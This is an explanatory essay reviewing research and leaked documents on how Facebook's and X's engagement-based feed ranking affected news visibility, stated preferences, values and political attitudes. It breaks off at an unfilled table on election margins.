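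Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, puts the changes among 63 emergency measures that Facebook prepared for the election. The company withdrew many of the NEQ measures after the vote, brought them back briefly after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and then withdrew them again. It kept at least one, which demoted videos from low-scoring publishers.

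*Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to Facebook staff, compared the emergency measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For example, Facebook had limited live videos that its systems predicted might be about the election, which affected many unrelated videos. That is a good reason to stop limiting live videos, but a weaker reason to reduce the weight on NEQ, which Facebook used in ordinary times anyway. However, nobody outside the company knows how much a permanent increase in that weight would have reduced visits to Facebook, and the benefit may have been modest. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 1.3 million desktop users in which low-quality publishers lost daily visits during the intervention but little of their monthly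 traffic.

### Turning politics down

In January 2021 Zuckerberg told investors that users didn't want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests in February in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post the company later updated with further steps. By August the company was giving less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts, and more to how likely they were to react negatively. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

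The public wording understated the change. According to an internal document, Facebook had entirely stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments or shares. In the earlier example of three posts, this would remove the insult's main advantage. Staff considered the approach "defensible" because it didn't require anyone to decide which views to suppress. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out...* adds that people used Facebook less as a result and that the company apparently thought the loss worthwhile. If so, Facebook did sometimes accept less use for a public benefit.

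In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board were tired of complaints about bias and censorship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted on Election Law Blog. They chose the most drastic of the options they considered and told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Unlike the adjustments to the formula, this decision set a goal for the whole company.

The demotion reduced views of outlets that Facebook rated as high-quality more than views of outlets that users trusted less, probably because established newsrooms do much of the reporting on sensitive topics. According to Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, engagement fell by 40 to 60% for traditional outlets such as CNN and Fox News. Complaints about misinformation rose, and users gave less to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool.

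An internal presentation warned that most users wanted to see as much civic content as they already did, or more, and that they were bothered by its divisiveness and misinformation. The policy didn't help Facebook's reputation either, since about 60% of American users thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics both before and after the change.

By the end of June 2022 Zuckerberg had dropped the harshest demotion, after an internal analysis found that it came at a "high and inefficient cost". The milder changes stayed. In April 2023 Meta said it was relying even less on engagement and more on surveys about which posts were informative or worth people's time. It also said it was taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row. By then, political content had fallen from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, according to internal estimates quoted by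 Social Media Today.

### The reversal

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and of its special treatment of politics. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* highlighted a passage near the end, where the executive Joel Kaplan wrote that Meta was demoting too many posts merely because its systems predicted that they might break the rules. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the ranking changes were the least clear part of the reversal and probably the most important. Fact-checkers had never covered much of the platform, and one estimate found only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020.

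Meta made further changes in July 2025, when it removed fourteen guidelines from its public list of the content it demotes. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* lists the deleted entries, which include unoriginal news articles, posts with signs of suspicious virality, and "ad farms". Removing "ad farms" is odd, because demoting ad-filled pages had mostly raised retention in Facebook's earlier experiments. Meta may now handle such pages differently.

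Meta's current policy, *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025), dates from 18 September 2025. Meta now treats political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Users can still adjust how much political content they see, but the default has changed. Users who moved away from the default could expect more political content when Facebook introduced the setting in September 2024, but less by May 2025. The policy doesn't include ranking weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether predicted comments and shares once again raise the ranking of political posts.

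Talaga and colleagues measured how the demotion and the reversal affected news. They collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, along with the 7.9 billion reactions to them, and looked for the dates when reactions shifted.

| Period | Average reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
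| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions fell by 78% from the first row to the lowest, far more than after the 2018 change. The news organisations posted about as often as before, and their websites kept most of their visitors. For comparison, the researchers followed 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Reactions to these pages followed the same trend as reactions to news until 2021, then rose while reactions to news fell. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, but the gap is hard to explain without the changes to ranking.

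Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions per post. Around elections they had drawn more than reputable outlets, but during the demotion all the groups fell to a similar level. This seems to contradict the internal finding that high-quality publishers suffered more. But the internal figures measured views during the harshest phase, in the first half of 2022, while Talaga and colleagues counted reactions over several years and graded outlets by outside ratings.

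Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained from the reversal, and the high-quality ones did not recover. However, the data end only five weeks after Meta's announcement, during the turbulent first weeks of a new presidency. The estimated date of the upturn is 9 December, a month before the announcement, with a margin of error from mid-November to mid-January. Talaga and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new ranking from that of the news at the time.

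### Meta's answers and the limits of the documents

Meta's main defence is that Facebook did not cause America's divisions. In the 2021 memo, the company told staff that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed and has fallen in several countries where many people use it. The memo also said that the 2018 change was based on research into well-being and that the company does not profit from polarization. The historical facts count against the claim that Facebook is the chief cause, but Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower charge that the formula rewarded attacks and that parties responded by making more of them.

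Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne responded to the charge that the company put growth first by saying that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters who covered the leaked documents, disagrees about how much growth mattered. He says in Harvard Magazine's *Facebook's Failures* (2024) that a change that cut misinformation by 30% but also cut daily use by 0.1%, for example, was "dead on arrival".

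Others put more of the blame on politics. A draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), including Jackson, argues that fear of angering Republicans did more than the desire for engagement to keep Facebook from acting. The committee was the congressional body that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Roose and colleagues describe two cases that fit the memo's argument. Policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, and they limited a demotion of posts that attract hateful comments, both because the changes would have affected right-wing publishers or their readers most. Rosen disputes this, saying that the notification tool hadn't worked as well as hoped and that the demotion could have punished publishers for comments by their followers, or by opponents who wanted to harm them.

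Each explanation can be right about different decisions. Growth metrics clearly shaped the limits on fixes to resharing and the weaker "bad for the world" demotion, while complaints of bias prompted the late-2021 order to mute politics, which made news less visible.

The leaked documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff measured, proposed and told their managers, since they were writing for colleagues, but weaker evidence of why executives decided as they did. Zuckerberg's condition about MSI comes from Stepanov's notes on a meeting, and the two vetoes come from unnamed people who, according to Osborne, had no decision-making authority. The collection is also incomplete, so a repair that managers seem to have ignored may have failed a test whose results weren't leaked. The Polish party's estimate of its own negativity doesn't show how Polish voters came to feel about each other,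 which would take a comparison with people who saw a different feed.

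## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

Zuckerberg said, based on Facebook's private data, that people engage more with some posts they later say they dislike. Outside researchers can check whether the same thing happens elsewhere by using a browser extension to copy the posts a feed would show a user, then asking the user about each one.

### Tweets that Twitter ranked highly

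Older studies looked mainly at which posts get engagement. They found that tweets with more emotional language, or more hostility towards the other political side, tended to get more likes and shares, though attempts to replicate these findings had mixed results. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that these studies also ignored whom people follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see and share angry tweets however the feed is ranked.

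Their own study deals with this by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. An extension hid each user's ranked feed behind an overlay and copied its first ten tweets, while the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and judged the author's emotions, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

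The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| "I want tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
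| "I want tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Users liked the ranked selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less. This gain in satisfaction is small for a system that considerably increased the time people spent on Twitter in the company's own tests.

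Readers reported that the ranked feed made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test for whatever brings people back.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating every tweet in a list is not much like scrolling. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline because, over the years, the ranking influences whom people follow and what others post. The comparison may therefore understate the ranking's effect.

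### Ranking by the answers instead

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then chose the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

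Nearly all of the improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate.

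Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by dropping hostile tweets first. Ties are common because the survey allowed only three answers. If a user says yes to fourteen tweets and four have to be left out, dropping the four most hostile doesn't lower the feed's survey score. This version greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more of their own side. However, the pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's engagement formula had picked about half of it. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

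### What people value and what X promotes

A person can want to see a post without thinking it reflects anything important. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their broader values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and hedonism. The values come from a list by the psychologist Schwartz that researchers have validated across cultures.

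The researchers used a language model trained on human judgments to label the values that each post expressed. *Whose Values?* describes the method. They then took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed. That gave them two orderings of the 19 values, one by importance to the person and one by how much the ranking favoured them. A rank correlation of 1 means the orderings are identical, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

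| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that suit them. The correlation for all posts from followed accounts was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. Among these posts, X's ranking favoured those about tradition, security and obeying rules, and held back those about caring, dependability and concern for all people. The overall correlation was −0.150.

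This relationship is weak, and for Republicans it is nearly absent. It also describes only which posts gained from ranking, not the whole feed, so a user whose followed accounts mostly share her values will still see plenty of posts that fit those values. Participants seem to have noticed little of the mismatch, since those in both parties thought the ranking suited their values somewhat better than it did.

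### How an angry reply becomes a request for more

In the table, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, and only replies did not. *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford University's news article about the study, makes a more general claim than the table supports when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 formula gave replies a weight of 13.5, compared with 0.5 for likes. The model predicts whether a user will reply, regardless of whether the reply will be friendly. "Congratulations!" and "You should be ashamed" both teach the model that this user replies to this kind of post.

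Suppose a user, Maria, follows an old friend and a senator she can't stand. The model predicts a 20% chance that she will like the friend's latest post and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. With the 2023 weights, the post scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. The model predicts no chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for the senator's post, which scores 0.135. Maria then spends an evening arguing under the senator's posts. The model raises the chance of a reply to 3%, so the senator's next post scores 0.405 and ranks above the friend's. Maria now sees more of the senator's posts, has more opportunities to argue, and gives the model more evidence that she will reply. She could have pressed "not interested", which the 2023 formula also weighted heavily, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted. But when she writes an angry reply, nothing tells her that it will help the senator's next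 post rank higher.

Epstein and colleagues propose that this loop explains both the mismatch and the gap between the parties, but they did not test it by experiment. Their data on people's own engagement are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies, which is too few to give much confidence in a difference between the parties.

Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he responded to the study by writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing users more of it. He said X had fixed this a month earlier by boosting the reply predictor for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by "[an] order of magnitude".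 He called it a 15-fold boost, but in the published code the reply weight for mutual follows is only four times the usual one.

X has not released data behind the tenfold claim. In Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Bier more modestly describes a "small tweak" to make mutual follows more visible. In one user's count, reported in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, accounts he followed rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items after that tweak, a change in the claimed direction.

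Li and Gao, by contrast, class replies as slow, thoughtful engagement. They find that replies make up 46% of the engagement on tweets linking to credible sources, but 33% on tweets linking to unreliable ones. The two accounts are compatible, because writing a reply takes effort whether the writer is thoughtful or angry. Giving replies a high weight in the ranking could therefore help both credible sources and pointless quarrels.

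### Which side gains

A third way to study a feed is to simulate its users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of X that ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey-based scheme of political types. Every day, the model read each account's ranked and chronological feeds, and it could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore the post.

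The researchers measured amplification as the percentage by which a type of post was more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Toxic posts, for example, made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked feed, an amplification of 39%.

| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
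| Polarizing | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |

The extra toxicity for left-leaning accounts resembles the gap that Epstein and colleagues found between Democrats and Republicans. But these accounts could not write replies, so the toxicity can't be a response to angry replies of their own. Their likes and follows may have led X to treat them like real users who argue a lot, or toxic posts may have been more common in the material X recommended to them.

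Earlier research had found that X favours the right. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, used a long-running experiment that had kept 1% of Twitter's users on the chronological feed. Right-leaning politicians and news sources gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones, though the team found no sign that extreme groups gained more. A 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 users, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), compared the two feeds again. According to Nature Asia, the ranked feed contained more conservative and activist posts and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets.

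These results agree on the direction but not on the cause or on who is affected, partly because the studies cover different periods. Huszár and colleagues published before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, while Milli and colleagues collected their tweets in February 2023. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2023 tweets, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts gained reach if Musk had replied to or reposted them, and if they posted more material that stirred up conflict. After adjusting for these and other characteristics, the study found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts, although left-leaning ones still lost some reach. Musk's attention can't fully explain the right's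 advantage, because ranking already favoured the right before he bought the company.

The studies also use different baselines. Epstein and colleagues considered only posts from followed accounts, while the AI-agent audit compared whole feeds, including the posts by strangers that X adds to the ranked one. Efstratiou and colleagues cite another audit with simulated users, from the 2024 election, in which right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure to people who did not follow them, an effect that a study restricted to followed accounts would miss.

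The effect of ranking on political exposure appears to depend on the user's own politics. Milli and colleagues found that ranking raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%, while the AI-agent audit found that it hid left-leaning posts from right-leaning accounts. These findings are largely compatible because about three-quarters of the 2023 participants leaned left. Their average mostly describes left-leaning users, who also saw more from the right in the audit. Simulated accounts let researchers fix users' politics beforehand, but these accounts were new, their tastes came from GPT-4o, and nobody can ask them what they would have preferred.

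Ranking by engagement can make a feed angrier even without Musk or a preference for conservatives. Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking. Researchers built three feeds and assigned each of 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of them. The feed ranked by engagement showed more moral outrage and more politics.

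### Are the survey answers any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. A person may tell a researcher that she wants serious news because that sounds respectable, and then choose to read gossip. If so, the gap between what feeds show and what people say they want reflects a flaw in the surveys.

Some of the evidence already described counts against this. If participants had been trying to look good to Milli and colleagues, they should have rejected insults aimed at their opponents, and they didn't. Stated values also predicted whom people followed and what they reposted, so they are related to behaviour, although follows and reposts are partly a public display too. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users recognised a feed re-ranked by one chosen value 73% of the time and by several values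 62% of the time, both better than chance.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the objection more directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read various news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, and trained a model to predict each answer. They then gave 6,488 new participants an article selected at random or using one of the two predictions. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles. Ratings are out of 7.

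| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the "ideal" article enjoyed it less but thought it had done them more good. They also named a monthly price for the service that was 19% higher. This fits the potato-chip problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, and it shows that people still endorse their ideals after experiencing the results, at least after one article. But the outcomes are again mostly survey answers. Nobody paid the higher price, and the experiment did not track who came back.

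Clicks are not worthless either. The "actual" article was more enjoyable, and enjoyment is a respectable reason to open an app.

Questions about single posts also fail to capture what people want from a feed as a whole, even if they answer honestly. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged the whole feed, weighing the variety and balance of its viewpoints, and their answers partly reflected what they thought other people should see. Someone can say yes to each of ten posts from her own side and still not want a feed made up only of such posts.

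## Do engagement-ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Milli and colleagues also asked their Twitter users how each tweet made them feel about the two political sides. Compared with tweets from the chronological feed, those from the ranked feed tended to make people feel warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other. These reactions may be brief, so to test for lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then ask about politics in general. One team did this with Meta's help during the 2020 US election and found almost no effect on attitudes, while another did so on X in 2023, without the company's help, and found a shift to the right.

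### Switching the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

The Meta project paired company researchers with academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. According to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), the academics had final say over the research and writing, and Meta could not censor the findings. Three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In each, the team changed the feeds of a random group of consenting users and left a control group on the normal ranking.

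| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political posts and more from untrustworthy sources |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% |

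Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led the first two experiments. People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that TikTok use rose by 36% and YouTube use by 20%.

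On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from about 3%, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Facebook's ranking had apparently been showing users fewer posts from untrustworthy sources and more uncivil posts. A formula that combines quality scores with predicted comments could easily have both effects.

Removing reshares reduced time spent on Facebook by a smaller amount, about 5%. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares also left people knowing less about the news. Guess explained that more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares inform people on balance even though they also spread some misinformation.

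The third experiment tested the idea that people live in echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. On a typical day, treated participants saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. Politically mixed sources filled more of the gap than opposing ones did. Treated participants were more likely to react to or comment on each like-minded post they still saw.

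The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes from any of the three changes. The surveys measured affective polarization, opinions on issues and views of the candidates, among other things. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects within particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little knowledge of politics, but none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

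Cunningham (2023) complains that almost everyone described the results of these experiments as "no effect" without saying how large an effect the experiments could have missed. The estimated effects on affective polarization were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. His figures imply that 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.7 points on the gap between people's 0-to-100 ratings of the two parties. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 25 points in 40 years.

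Some experts had expected effects too small for these experiments to detect. The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* records forecasts of 0.02 standard deviations or less for every survey outcome, so a null result could hardly have surprised the post's author or changed their mind.

### The dispute over the emergency measures

Facebook's emergency election measures overlapped with the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess's team had not reported these measures, even though they changed the ranked feed used as the control. Under one measure Jackson describes, if Facebook's software was 60% confident that a post was hate speech, for example, the post lost 60% of its distribution. Another, which Facebook withdrew on 30 November, applied to posts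 containing keywords linked to claims of voter fraud.

Guess's team had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same result as the rise of more than two-thirds, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline. In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage.

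To estimate roughly how much, we can set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, which makes the ranked feed's share 59. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 78 without them. It would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by 22% instead of 41%. The right correction may be smaller, because election day fell almost six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment. But its size is uncertain, because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and Meta has not published when most of the measures began and ended.

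According to Jackson, Guess's team stands by its methods and results, and points out that it had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original article also acknowledged that a different ranking system could have produced different results. These caveats are a fair reply to the charge of overclaiming, but readers of the article could not have known that the control feed had changed partway through.

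The criticism matters less for attitudes. The control group had used Facebook's ordinary feed before the emergency measures began, and the first post-election survey opened on 4 November, the day after the vote. Still, Cunningham notes that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments started, so the experiments compared two feeds with fairly little of it.

Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They don't show that Meta did so, and the US election was an obvious other reason for its emergency measures in November 2020.

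### Switching the ranking on at X

X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation. In July 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed for about seven weeks and answering a second survey, and 4,965 did so. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

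Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off, which the Meta project had not done. The table gives the results in percentages.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
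| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching on the engagement-ranked feed raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Switching it off had no significant effect on either outcome. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

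The results for switching the ranked feed on come from only 1,206 people, so they are imprecise: the 4.7-point shift could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the 5.5-point shift from 0.8 to 10.2. With this many outcomes, one or two could also pass the usual significance test by luck. Gauthier and colleagues address this by combining all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large about four times in a thousand. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, with Democrats barely moving, though the sample is too small to be sure.

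### Why switching off doesn't undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think ranked feeds affect political attitudes through the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news outlets wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. People who switched to the ranked feed saw more posts from conservative activists and began to follow some of them, so those activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds.

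Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, six of them conservative, and every account posts once a day. Her chronological feed is 15% conservative. She tries the ranked feed for seven weeks and follows five conservative activists she finds there. When she switches back, the ranked feed still affects what she sees because she continues to follow them, and 11 of her 45 daily posts, or 24%, are conservative.

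The researchers found a change of almost exactly this size. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among those who had switched to the ranked feed than among those who had stayed on the chronological one. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. The evidence is still thin, since only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most participants had started on the ranked feed.

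The table of results also fits this explanation. The three groups who had used the ranked feed, before or during the experiment, gave similar answers, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. However, that group had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and users who did so were older, better educated and keener on hard news than the rest. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of user may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, and that this could also explain why switching feeds had an effect in only one direction.

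*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that null or conflicting results from large platform experiments may reflect hysteresis, in which a system doesn't return to its earlier state when the original cause goes away.

### How both sets of results can be right

The Meta project and the X experiment overlap less than their headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Affective polarization | Opinions on issues and events |
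|---|---|---|
| Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Ranking off, X | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Ranking on, X | No detectable effect | Conservative shift |
| Ranking on, Facebook and Instagram | Not tested | Not tested |

Experiments that made the same change got consistent results. The Meta project switched the ranking off for people who were used to it, and the X experiment found no effect when it did the same. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, also calls the two sets of findings complementary.

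That doesn't prove that switching the ranking on at Facebook would have changed anyone's attitudes. X's ranking favoured one side, so its effects on different users shifted the average. A feed that pushed liberals to the left and conservatives to the right could leave the average unchanged. Timing may also matter, because the Meta participants were in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign, when most people had made up their minds, while the X participants answered questions about investigations and a war that were still unfolding.

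Affective polarization didn't change in any of these experiments, although researchers have changed it with rankings they designed themselves. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are harder to change in a few weeks than opinions about the news.

Studies in which people give up social media altogether are another possible test, since leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which people who left Facebook for a month became less polarized. Cunningham is unconvinced because the study's polarization index included a question about how often people had seen news that explained each party's point of view, which giving up Facebook would affect. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. The study also found no significant effect on affective polarization.

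All of these results also come from feeds as they were at the time of the study. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 under pressure from TikTok. The 2020 experiment on Instagram therefore tested a product that no longer exists.

### What these experiments cannot detect

Like a company's launch tests, these experiments compare one group of users with another, so they miss anything that affects both groups equally.

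Some of a feed's influence reaches people through others. Iyer notes that participants on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If ranking widened the gap in someone's feelings about the parties by four points, one through her own feed and three through what her friends, relatives and colleagues had picked up from theirs, an experiment that switched off only her ranking would find an effect of one point. The indirect effect can also reach people who don't use the platform. Only about 21% of American adults use X, but Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that journalists and politicians carry what they find there into newspapers and broadcasts.

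The experiments also leave out any change in what people post. Clementson and Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* both raise this objection.

The third gap is effects that build up over years. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture these, although they found no sign that results differed between newer and long-standing Facebook users. Cunningham guesses that the overall effect is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, after allowing for longer exposure, effects on friends and family, and other differences between a short test and years of social media. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, a large part of the 1.1 by which affective polarization has grown.

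He still doubts that social media is the main cause. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and he estimates that social media accounts for only about a quarter of people's exposure to political news. These are better reasons for doubt than the experiments, which would give similar results whether the total effect was large or small.

### How large an effect would matter in a close election

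Small effects can decide elections. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes. If 5,000 of the winner's voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been a tie, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. In general:

share of users who must switch = winning margin ÷ (2 × share of voters who use the platform)

The table applies the formula to two invented platforms, one with about the reach of X and one that most voters use.

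| Winning margin | Platform used by 20% of voters | Platform used by 70% of voters |
|---|---|---|
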